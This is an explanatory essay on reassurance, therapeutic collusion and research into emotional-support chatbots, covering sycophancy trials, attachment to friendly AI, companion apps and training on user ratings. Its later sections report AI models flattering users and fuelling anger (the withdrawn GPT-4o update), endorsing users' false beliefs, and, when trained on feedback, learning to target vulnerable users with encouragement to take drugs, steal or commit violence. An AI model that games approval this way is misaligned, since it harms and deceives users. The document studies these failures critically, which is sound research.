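Causier and Salkovskis (2025), in *Fighting OCD together*, had 36 people with OCD imagine receiving reassurance and imagine receiving emotional support. Participants expected to feel less urge to seek reassurance after the support and rated it as more helpful for managing their emotions. These results are encouraging, but participants only imagined the support, and neither experiment followed people long enough to see whether support leads to recovery. The evidence for refusing reassurance also has gaps. In *What do you really need?* (2019), Neal and Radomsky point to a lack of controlled research on the technique and on whether clients accept it.

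Some people may not know they can ask for support. Seven of the ten people with health anxiety in Halldorsson and Salkovskis's study couldn't recall ever seeking any for their anxiety, even after the interviewer explained what seeking support meant.

### The same question every night for a month

Suppose the daughter rings a friend every evening and asks whether her father's death was her fault. The friend says of course not. Her distress drops from 8 out of 10 to 4 (these numbers are invented) and she sleeps, but by the next evening it is back at 8.

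After thirty calls, she could truthfully have rated every one as helpful, yet she is no better. Her average rating would make the friend look excellent, but a record of how she felt at 9:55 each night would show no change.

An honest answer might not have prevented this. On the first night, reply B, which admits that there may be no answer, gave her information she could use. By the thirtieth night, she knew it by heart and was asking for it as reassurance. The reply was still accurate, so someone judging only its words would have missed the change.

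A month of questions doesn't mean she has OCD, because grieving people often return to the same questions. If hers gradually become less urgent, her friend has little to worry about. He has more reason for concern if each answer relieves her for less time or she starts ringing at lunchtime as well. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, found that people who sought reassurance more intensely also felt more guilt. The guilt may well have come first, but if so, they still felt it after seeking reassurance.

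The friend shouldn't suddenly refuse to discuss it, because she might feel as abandoned as the people in the interviews did. He could tell her that his reassurance never seems to last, that he doesn't know whether an earlier visit would have saved her father, and that he is happy to stay on the phone anyway. Medical records might settle part of her question, which isn't true of most obsessional doubts, so opening the hospital letters could still help. But a letter could also give her something new to ask about.

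It isn't clear that she and her friend have been colluding. Both have avoided saying that the calls don't work, but she may never have told her friend that she wanted anything except comfort. Her counsellor knows that she wanted to find out what happened, so he would be colluding if he gave her the same nightly answer as her friend and never mentioned the letters.

### Can outcome scores reveal it?

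Therapists are not good at noticing when a client is doing badly. *Collecting Client Feedback* (Lambert and Shimokawa, 2011) describes a study in which therapists rated, after each session, how likely the client was to end up as a treatment failure. They knew that about 8% of clients at their clinic got worse. At that rate, about 44 of the 550 clients would have got worse, but the therapists predicted failure for only 3.

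*Routine outcome monitoring* is meant to correct this. Clients regularly complete a short questionnaire, and the therapist sees the scores. Lambert's version, the OQ-45, has 45 questions about symptoms, relationships and how well the client is managing in roles such as work. The system compares each client's scores with the typical recovery of people who began equally distressed, and alerts the therapist if the client is doing worse than expected. Some therapists also get problem-solving tools, including a questionnaire about the alliance, the client's motivation and her support outside therapy.

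Lambert and Shimokawa claim that such systems can halve the number of clients who get worse. Later estimates of the benefit have mostly been smaller:

| Analysis | Clients | Advantage of feedback (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Shimokawa | Off track, therapist sees scores | 0.52 |
| Lambert and Shimokawa | Off track, with problem-solving tools too | 0.70 |
| de Jong and colleagues | All | 0.15 |
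| de Jong and colleagues | Off track | 0.17 |
| Østergård and colleagues | Counselling settings | 0.45 |
| Østergård and colleagues | Psychiatric settings | 0.10 (not significant) |

(Lambert and Shimokawa report correlations of 0.25 and 0.33, which convert to the figures in the table.)

de Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients. An advantage of 0.15 means that the average patient whose therapist got feedback did better than about 56% of those whose therapist didn't. Patients also dropped out slightly less often. The earlier analysis behind Lambert and Shimokawa's figures for the OQ system included only studies by their own research group, which may partly explain why they were so much higher.

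*The effect of using the Partners for Change Outcome Management System* (Østergård, Randa and Hougaard, 2018) reviewed 18 studies of PCOMS, a rival system with two four-question forms, one about how the client is doing and one about the alliance. It found no effect in psychiatric settings. The result for counselling looks better, but nearly all of those studies came from researchers who favoured the system and measured outcomes only with its own form. Clients normally fill in the forms with the therapist present, and a client who lies to her therapist about how bad she feels can easily lie on the forms too.

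Therapists also have to act on the scores. De Jong and colleagues cite a study in which only half the therapists actively used the reports, and feedback helped only those therapists' patients. A counsellor who enjoys his Thursday sessions with the daughter has an extra reason to ignore a disappointing score.

Even if he reads every report, he may see nothing wrong. Six weeks of friendly conversation could make her feel better, which would keep her scores on track while the letters stayed in the drawer. A symptom questionnaire can show that a client isn't recovering. It can't show that she and her therapist have dropped her goal, but reviewing her original goals every few weeks would.

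An outsider can also help. Deliyanidis and colleagues say that people in a collusion often sense that something is wrong but can't tell what, and recommend that clinicians discuss such cases with a supervisor. The advice is unsurprising, since two of them do this kind of supervision, but a colleague with no stake in those pleasant hours would probably ask about the letters.

### Who decides what the client needs to face?

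The daughter might object that she was lonely, that the sessions are the best hour of her week, and that the letters are none of her counsellor's business. If he calls this collusion, he seems to be overruling a grown woman about her own life. Under the strict definition, he has even more power, because if the avoidance is unconscious, he can treat her denial as further evidence of it, and nothing she said could prove him wrong.

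Some doctors make a similar case for what they call "necessary collusion", arguing that vagueness preserves hope and gives patients time to take in a prognosis. Deliyanidis and colleagues respond by asking who benefits, since clinicians can't easily separate a patient's needs from their own. This is a fair question, but it also applies to frankness. They warn that well-meaning staff can end up pressing patients to express gratitude or say a serene goodbye. An oncologist who insists on an honest talk may likewise be relieving his own discomfort.

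The daughter's counsellor doesn't need a theory of what she ought to face, because he can go by what she told him. He might say that she came to find out what happened to her father, that they haven't mentioned it for six weeks, and that he wonders whether she still wants to know. If she says no, the goal has changed and she has chosen the comfort openly. If she says yes, they can get the letters out. Either way, the arrangement is no longer unspoken, so it is no longer collusion. Keeping quiet would also be paternalistic, because he would be deciding for her that she can't bear the subject.

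The client's answer may not be reliable. Clients who tell polite lies may say what they think the therapist hopes to hear, so the therapist should make either answer easy to give and ask again later. Deferring to a client with OCD is also harder, because she sincerely wants reassurance each time she asks for it. But she may also want to stop asking, much as Lewis's smoker wishes he didn't crave the cigarette. When she is calm, she and her husband can agree on how he will respond when she asks about the gas. If she later thinks the agreement was a mistake, she can change it when she is calm again.

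A doctor can ask a patient how much he wants to know, and who else should hear it, before the test results arrive, because asking a dying man whether he wants to be told would give him the news. If the patient says "tell my wife, not me", staff who talk to him about football are doing what he asked.

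## What does comfort from an AI do for people, at once and over weeks?

After thirty straight nights of calls from the daughter, a friend may start to sound tired or may tell her to open the hospital letters, but a chatbot will answer much as it did on the first night. Whether that is good for her depends on how the replies affect her that evening and how a month of them affects the rest of her life. Researchers have studied the effects of a single evening far more than the effects over months.

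### One message from a person or a chatbot

*AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (University of Manchester, 2026) describes five studies with 1,233 participants, run by Manchester psychologists and colleagues at Durham University. The studies compared comforting messages from people with messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models. The messages responded to ordinary upsets, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The researchers did not tell participants who wrote each message.

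In CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person*, two of the researchers, Sarah Walker and Belén López-Pérez, describe one of the experiments, in which 390 people imagined situations involving anger, fear or sadness and read a reply from either a person or an AI. Participants rated the AI's replies as more supportive for anger and fear, but the ratings did not differ reliably for sadness. In the fear scenario, people felt calmer after the AI's replies than after the human ones, but no less afraid. Sadness is the closest of the three emotions to grief, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a chatbot to comfort the daughter better than a person would.

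Chatbots often tell people that their feelings make sense, and the researchers tested whether this validation explained the AI's advantage. They found that it didn't, because adding or removing lines such as "I totally understand why you feel sad" made no difference to how helpful participants found the messages. According to *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, an earlier version of the paper, 196 people took part in this test. If half of them read each kind of message, the researchers would often have missed a benefit smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. They were also testing little more than a stock phrase, since a participant who imagines an untidy house hasn't confided anything personal for the writer to understand.

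Practical suggestions, such as breathing exercises, ways to reframe a thought and specific next steps, did help to explain the advantage. Participants found messages with such suggestions more comforting whether a person or an AI had written them, and human messages with comparable suggestions did as well as the AI's. This fits the film experiment, in which reframing left people less upset and sympathy alone did not.

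*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), an earlier experiment, also found that AI messages did better than human ones, in this case at making people feel heard. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the AI in this research concentrated on emotional support without overwhelming people with practical suggestions. Giving less advice may partly explain why it did well, whereas the AI in the later study did well partly because it gave useful advice.

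The two results are compatible because the teams measured different things. A suggestion can make someone feel better without making her feel heard, and too many suggestions may make her feel that the listener wants to be done with the problem. Walker and López-Pérez recommend asking whether the person wants advice and then offering one manageable step. For the daughter, that might mean offering to help her write down one question for the hospital.

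None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a friend. Walker and López-Pérez say that the human messages in this research generally came from strangers or were representative examples, and most participants were reacting to something imaginary. Unlike a stranger who has never met the daughter's father, her brother can mention how patient she was with him.

### The same words under two names

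People find a message less comforting when they think an AI wrote it. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, recipients felt less heard once they realised that a message came from an AI. The AI's better wording roughly offset this effect. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that recipients felt equally heard by people and by AI when Yin and colleagues labelled every message accurately.

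*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the nine experiments that Steigman mentions, which isolated the effect of labeling a reply as human or AI. The 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the replies. Those participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive than the others did, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings. Within this group, people who suspected that the writer had used AI found the replies less empathic.

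How close people feel to a chat partner also depends on whether they think it is an AI or a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in a text version of the "Fast Friends" procedure, in which partners get to know each other by answering increasingly personal questions. In emotionally engaging exchanges, participants felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one, but only if they believed the AI was a person.

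Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. In *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, people judged attempts to reframe a negative situation. Telling them that an AI had written a reframing lowered their opinion of it, but they still rated GPT-4's reframings as more effective than people's. Extra incentives made the human writers spend longer on their attempts but didn't narrow the gap. Many of the Manchester and Durham participants guessed correctly that a message came from an AI. In the studies where AI messages had the advantage, the messages don't seem to have helped those participants any less.

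These findings fit the earlier distinction between comfort that a leaflet could give and comfort that depends on someone being sorry. People who use a chatbot usually know what it is, so experiments that hide the source probably overstate how much emotional warmth helps them, though they may be a fair guide to the value of practical suggestions. Yin and colleagues also found a smaller penalty among people with a more positive view of AI, so the average penalty could shrink as people get used to chatbots. Alternatively, people who like AI may always have cared less about who was writing to them.

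People still prefer a human when they can have one. Rubin and colleagues' participants consistently chose human interaction when they wanted emotional engagement, and Walker and López-Pérez add that they did so even if it meant waiting longer. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* states its main finding in its title, and *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, calls the mismatch between people's choices and their ratings a paradox.

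People can prefer a message that they rate as worse. If asked, a grieving daughter might rate the verse in a shop-bought sympathy card above anything a friend could write. She could still prefer the friend's clumsy note, because she wanted to hear from him.

The label may also matter less in a longer exchange than in a single message. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study of 25-minute conversations in which people disclosed their emotions. They benefited emotionally and psychologically whether they thought they were talking to a person or an AI. This resembles Zech's interviews, where students who talked about an upsetting event felt that it had helped, and it raises the same doubt about whether the benefit lasts.

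### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues looked for lasting effects in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which reports five studies with a total of 3,075 people. They used one version of GPT-4o and varied its behaviour with instructions. The *sycophantic* system agreed with users and supported their views. The *neutral* system presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a second step removed any remaining validating or affirming language. Two of the studies also included a *challenging* system, which questioned users' views and offered counterarguments.

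First, the researchers asked 228 people what support they would want with a personal problem, from someone close to them or from an AI. People considered emotional support more important from those close to them than from an AI, by 0.77 standard deviations. The difference was 0.64 for "esteem support", such as recognition of their strengths. People had no clear preference between the two for information.

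Another 391 people then talked to one of the systems about a problem. They rated the sycophantic system higher than the neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and esteem support (0.73), but not for information. The sycophantic system thus gave people the kinds of support that others had said they wanted mainly from friends and family.

In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the systems and then imagined discussing it with a partner, friend or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic system expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). They only imagined the second conversation, and a real one might have gone well.

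The longest study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Some used no AI, and the rest had twelve conversations with the sycophantic, neutral or challenging system, choosing from 16 topics. The researchers picked topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

Users of the sycophantic system felt better after their conversations than users of the neutral one. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt more understood and were more inclined to follow the advice. Feeling understood was the only one of these measures that rose over the three weeks. Outside the conversations, the two groups differed much less:

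| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility (accepting that one's own views may be wrong) | No significant difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference | 0.06 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 |
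| Preferring close friends and family to the AI for advice | Weaker preference | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | Less satisfied | 0.20 |

People benefited from the comfort they felt after each conversation, but it didn't build into a better mood in general. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in how the three systems affected emotional well-being.

The loss of social satisfaction is the study's most worrying result, but it is small. Users of the sycophantic system averaged 5.51 on a 7-point scale, and users of the neutral system averaged 5.70. The average neutral user was more satisfied than about 58% of users of the sycophantic system; with no difference between the systems, this would be 50%. Ibrahim and colleagues also preregistered this measure only as exploratory. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for people's advice differed significantly, by 0.37 points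 on a 7-point scale. That difference appeared early and persisted, so it is hard to say how much the later weeks added.

Both groups talked to an AI, so agreement may have lowered satisfaction, or impartial discussion of people's problems may have raised it. For example, a user might have got on better with her sister that week after the neutral system asked her to consider her sister's side.

Ibrahim and colleagues favour another explanation, that people may have been judging their friends against an unusually agreeable listener. Users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but for users of the sycophantic one the gap was only 0.13. In a statistical analysis, this narrowing accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomly assign the gap. For example, someone whose friends have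 been short with her all week will feel less understood by them and less satisfied with them, whatever her chatbot does.

A further study of 1,099 people tested whether agreement turns users against the people they are in conflict with. One conversation with the sycophantic system made users no more inclined to blame the other person and no worse at seeing that person's side. Twelve conversations might have a different effect, especially since the sycophantic system's advice in the long study was more focused on the user and less considerate of others.

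The comparison also makes it difficult to separate validation from agreement. The neutral system gave no opinion on what users had done, but the extra step also removed validating language. Someone who confessed to ignoring her mother's calls might have missed being told she was right, or only being told that it sounded exhausting. A fourth version that validated users' feelings without endorsing their actions would have been useful. Ordinary chatbots are also more affirming than this neutral one, so a user who switches between commercial products would probably notice less of a difference.

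In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three systems, without labels, and said which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging system more often called its advice the most objective. So they apparently knew they were choosing company over advice, which is reasonable when someone is having a bad evening. However, the study didn't offer a person as an option, and each conversation lasted only three turns.

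### Liking it less and missing it more

A chatbot can be friendly without agreeing with anyone. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how far an AI behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking version joked, simulated emotions, talked about supposed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user. To produce it, the researchers used a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations:

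> altered state = original state + λ × steering vector

Setting λ to +1 made the model warm and sociable, and setting it to −1 made it cold and formal. By varying λ, the researchers could adjust the model's friendliness in small steps, and users could not easily change it through conversation.

They assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday. Some discussed emotional and personal topics, and others discussed government policy. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. All the differences below are in points out of 100, averaged over the month:

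| Users' rating | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.34 |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Relied on it, for example by acting on its advice | +2.71 |
| Comfortable sharing personal information | +2.47 |

People enjoyed the friendlier versions more but found them no more helpful, and the extra enjoyment faded. They rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, as if people had grown tired of the jokes and got used to the formality. People also found moderate friendliness more appealing than extreme friendliness.

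Sadness when the conversations ended, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions, and faster for the friendly ones. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists also see in addiction, where people may go on craving something they enjoy less and less.

That interpretation goes further than the evidence. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, and people are often sorry when something ends even if it had begun to bore them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades in healthy relationships while attachment deepens. They are more concerned that people felt less understood and connected as the weeks passed, by 1.70 points a week, so the attachment was not growing out of a better relationship.

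Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, felt slightly more understood over time. Many of Kirk and colleagues' participants were discussing policy, which gives a chatbot little chance to understand anyone. That may explain part of the decline in their study but not all of it, because the decline also occurred among people discussing their own lives. The two teams used different models and asked different questions, and we can't assume that either trend is typical.

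Over the month, people who discussed emotional topics with the AI rated it 4.34 points less helpful than people who discussed policy did, but their reliance on it was 8.61 points higher. The gap in reliance grew from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. Perhaps a chatbot can explain a tax proposal well in ten minutes but can't do much about problems in a marriage in that time, so people keep bringing them up.

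Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health after four weeks. The participants were a cross-section of British adults, many of whom presumably had no particular problem to recover from. The result shows that a daily chat with an AI doesn't do much for the average person, but not what it would do for someone recently widowed.

Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model behaved like their experimental model with λ set to about 0.28, which is closer to the moderate versions that people liked and became attached to than to the extreme ones.

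### Advice, memory and loneliness

Newer chatbots can also remember what users have told them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a questionnaire about the user, and a third had no information about the user. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close users found the AI. Personalisation made some difference to how people took advice and shared information.

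All the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI systems. Their study had no comparison group without an AI, and the topic changed every day, so the effect of "repeated use" could partly come from talking about new subjects or thinking about one's relationships all week.

In their pilot study, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, much as friends who co-ruminate can, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to stop this. The main trial therefore tested a chatbot that was already less likely to escalate.

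People also act on what chatbots tell them. Akbulut and colleagues describe a study in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice about their health, careers or relationships. The study's title gives its main findings: *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau et al., 2025). The advice may still have been good, since someone can sensibly start looking for another job and be no happier a few weeks later. But following a chatbot's advice, like being comforted by a chatbot, is poor evidence that one's life has improved.

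People don't automatically follow AI advice. Akbulut and colleagues mention an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice if its reasons were bad. But the daughter may still accept reply A, because its reason, that nothing could have saved her father, sounds good.

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which chatbots improved people's mood and reduced their loneliness in the short term. A 2026 study of longer-term effects by Li and colleagues, as summarised by Metko, suggests that AI may be good for an immediate lift, but that relationships with people do more to reduce loneliness in the long run. Metko also mentions another long-term study, in which people who sought social support from chatbots became lonelier.

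The immediate improvement in mood still matters. Someone who is alone at two in the morning may have no friend to call, in which case the fair comparison is between talking to a chatbot and lying awake. But if she can choose between spending an hour a day with a chatbot and joining a choir, the long-term results are a reason to join the choir.

Chatbots designed for therapy have a better record than these trials suggest. Zhang and colleagues note that systems built explicitly for psychological support can have positive outcomes. This makes sense if agreement on tasks matters more than the bond, because a therapy program gives people tasks. Such programs also tend to attract people with symptoms, who have more room to improve than the general public. So we shouldn't conclude from Kirk and colleagues' trial that software can't help people recover, or from a successful therapy program that a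 friendly companion will.

### Who turns to a companion, and what for?

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, including romantic partners, mentors and supposed therapists. They asked users about their well-being, how many people they were close to, how intensively they used the service and how much they disclosed. The researchers also analyzed chat histories that 237 users shared, which contained 464,687 messages.

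People's stated reasons for using the service only roughly matched what they did there. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason, but 51.0% described their favourite character with words such as "friend" or "partner". Of those who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. About 80% of the shared sessions involved emotional or social support. Some of this was role play, in which a user may comfort or kiss a character as part of a story.

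More intensive use in general went with higher well-being. People whose main purpose was companionship, however, reported lower well-being than others:

| What Zhang and colleagues compared | Coefficient | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of people who mainly wanted companionship, compared with others | −0.48 | −0.70 to −0.25 |
| Change in that difference with more intensive use | −0.31 | −0.56 to −0.06 |
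| Change in that difference with more self-disclosure | −0.38 | −0.63 to −0.14 |

The negative numbers in the last two rows mean that the difference was larger among people who used the service more intensively or disclosed more. Someone who spends an hour a night writing detective stories with a character may therefore be doing fine, while someone who spends that hour confiding in one is more likely to be unhappy, and a company that recorded only hours of use could not tell them apart.

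People with fewer close relationships were more likely to seek companionship from their chatbots and disclosed more to them. The link with companionship was weak, though. Network size, age, gender and the other characteristics in the analysis together explained only about 3% of the variation in who used the service mainly for company. Contrary to the stereotype, single people were slightly less likely than others to do so. Companionship use also didn't change the link between having few close relationships and lower well-being, so there was no sign that chatbots made up for a lack of close relationships or made matters worse for people who lacked them.

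A survey like this can't show that companions make people unhappy. Suppose the daughter joins Character.AI a month after the funeral and tells a character about her father every night. In the data, she would appear as someone who uses the app intensively for companionship, discloses a lot, and has low well-being. Her father's death would explain all of it. Because the survey recorded her only once, it couldn't show whether she felt better or worse than she would have without the character.

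The measure of well-being also makes this harder, because its six items covered loneliness, social support and sense of belonging as well as life satisfaction and mood. A lonely person scores low by definition, and lonely people have a reason to want a companion. Some of the link between companionship and low well-being would therefore appear even if the chatbots had no effect.

Disclosure could also have more than one explanation. Telling a chatbot everything may keep people from telling a friend who could help, or people may confide more because their troubles are worse. Research on talking to friends had the same problem.

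Random assignment would deal with these problems, but the largest trial of friendly AI used a cross-section of the public, and the survey of people who seek out companions had no random assignment. A better test would recruit people who are lonely or recently bereaved and randomly give some an AI companion, some an equal amount of time with another person, and some neither. It would measure their loneliness again several months after the conversations ended. Participants could also report after each conversation whether it had comforted them, so that researchers could learn how closely that comfort was related to loneliness months later.

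## How should comfort count when supportive chatbots are trained and judged?

A trial that followed bereaved people for months could show how comfort relates to loneliness, but a developer who wants to improve a chatbot this week mostly has users' ratings to go on. Satisfied therapy clients recover slightly more on average, but training a chatbot on ratings may not help its users even slightly, because ratings can stop predicting benefit once a chatbot is trained on them.

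The clinic manager who picked the most satisfied of ten clients gained a little because she was choosing among clients who already existed. Training creates new replies and keeps changing them in whatever way raises the rating. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a user's rating is the sum of two things:

> rating = benefit of the reply + pleasure of hearing agreement

Before training, the chatbot agrees with everyone to about the same extent, which adds 1 point to each reply's rating. A reply with a benefit of 6 is rated 7 and one with a benefit of 3 is rated 4, so the more helpful reply gets the higher rating. During training, the chatbot tries many variations, and those with higher ratings become more common. Adding a sentence that takes a grieving woman's side is easier than working out what she needs to hear. After many rounds, a typical reply might have a benefit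 of 4 and get 6 points for agreement. Its rating of 10 is higher than the 7 given to the earlier reply, even though its benefit is 4 instead of 6.

How much training encourages sycophancy depends on how much people reward agreement. Naveed and Fain's deliberately sycophantic chatbots did not score significantly higher than an ordinary one. If that were typical, training on such scores would do little to make chatbots more sycophantic.

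### The update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, including scores for whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

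Before the release, a few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The standard test results looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Results from a trial of the new version with a small number of users also looked good. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it includes no figures. OpenAI changed several things together, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up score contributed. Whatever the cause, the user trial shows that users' approval didn't reveal a problem serious enough for OpenAI to withdraw the model days later.

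Sycophancy can leave people feeling worse. A chatbot that fuels someone's anger at her sister is agreeing with her, but she may well end the conversation more upset than she began it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous", which makes the fault sound like too much comfort, and that is only partly right.

### When a few users reward bad advice

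In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that already behaved safely and trained it on approval from users played by other language models. In one setting, a user tells a chatbot therapist that he badly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gives a thumbs-up if the chatbot supports him. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings after each round of conversations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users to take drugs, steal and commit violence.

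That isn't very surprising, since the simulated users rewarded encouragement. But the researchers also tried a version in which only 2% of users did so and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged only them. Some descriptions implied that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the pattern remained when the researchers removed that clue.

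If ratings follow benefit for 98 of every 100 users, the overall correlation can still look strong while the other two get terrible advice. Standard sycophancy tests also missed this problem, because the model's scores were no different after training. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the chatbot usually knows nothing about them.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and wrote the instructions that determined what those users would reward. Their experiment therefore shows what training would do if some people approved of such replies, but not how many people would approve.

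In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real users' conversations with Claude for those with the potential to *disempower* the user, meaning to leave them with false beliefs, moral judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A Claude model sorted 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

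Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Claude seldom invented falsehoods. More often, it endorsed what the user already believed, for example that relatives or colleagues were conspiring against her.

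Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers then tested a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer and supplies the reward during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

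The higher approval doesn't prove that people like being disempowered. Conversations about relationships may get more approval than conversations about software even without any disempowerment, since someone whose program still crashes has a reason to press thumbs-down. The researchers also measured potential rather than actual harm, so some of the approval may have come from people the conversation helped.

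### Making "feeling better" the target

In all these cases approval stood in for quality. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, instead trained a chatbot directly to improve a user's mood. The user was again a simulation, and training worked as follows:

1. A language model plays a distressed person with a personality, a history and a hidden wish, such as wanting sincere praise.
2. The chatbot replies, under instructions to make a friend feel better.
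3. The model playing the user considers what the reply means, whether it suits the hidden wish and how the character would feel. It then raises or lowers the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points.
4. The conversation continues until the score reaches 100 or 0, or the chatbot runs out of turns.
5. The chatbot's reward depends on the final score:

> reward = final emotion score ÷ 100

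A training algorithm then makes the chatbot more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards. The researchers tried two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each conversation with an estimate of how well it was likely to go. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the chatbot attempt the same scenario several times and compares the attempts. In some versions, the chatbot also had to write out its thinking before each reply.

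Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 scenarios and tested it on another 100:

| Version | Average final emotion score | Conversations that reached 100 | Conversations that ended below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO, no written thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO, written thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, no written thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
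| GRPO, written thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

The best version scored close to much larger models from mid-2025, including GPT-4o (79.9) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4). Its score on a mathematics test fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

Some of the improvement may be specific to the test. The same model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in training and testing, so the chatbot may partly have learned to give replies that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. The researchers call the rewards "verifiable" because anyone can inspect the reasoning behind each score, but this can't verify that a person would have felt better.

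The chatbot could not succeed just by flattering everyone. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wanted agreement that she wasn't at fault, and in 57 she wanted praise. But in another 66 she wanted a critical analysis of what had gone wrong, and in 66 more she wanted help reflecting on herself. Rewarding a reply for suiting what the user wanted is better than rewarding any reply that gets a thumbs-up.

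Even so, praise and empathy became much more common during training, while advice and analysis stayed rare. This is odd, because in 184 of the scenarios (37%) the user wanted advice or some kind of analysis. Wang and colleagues describe advice and analysis as "low-effort shortcuts" that the reward discourages, but a user who came for advice is unlikely to see it as a shortcut.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether a reply is true. A simulated version of the bereaved daughter might have a hidden wish to hear that she wasn't at fault. Reply A fits that wish exactly by assuring her that nothing she did could have mattered, while reply B fits it less well because it admits that there may be no answer. Reply A would probably get the highest reward, since the instructions for scoring emotion don't mention accuracy.

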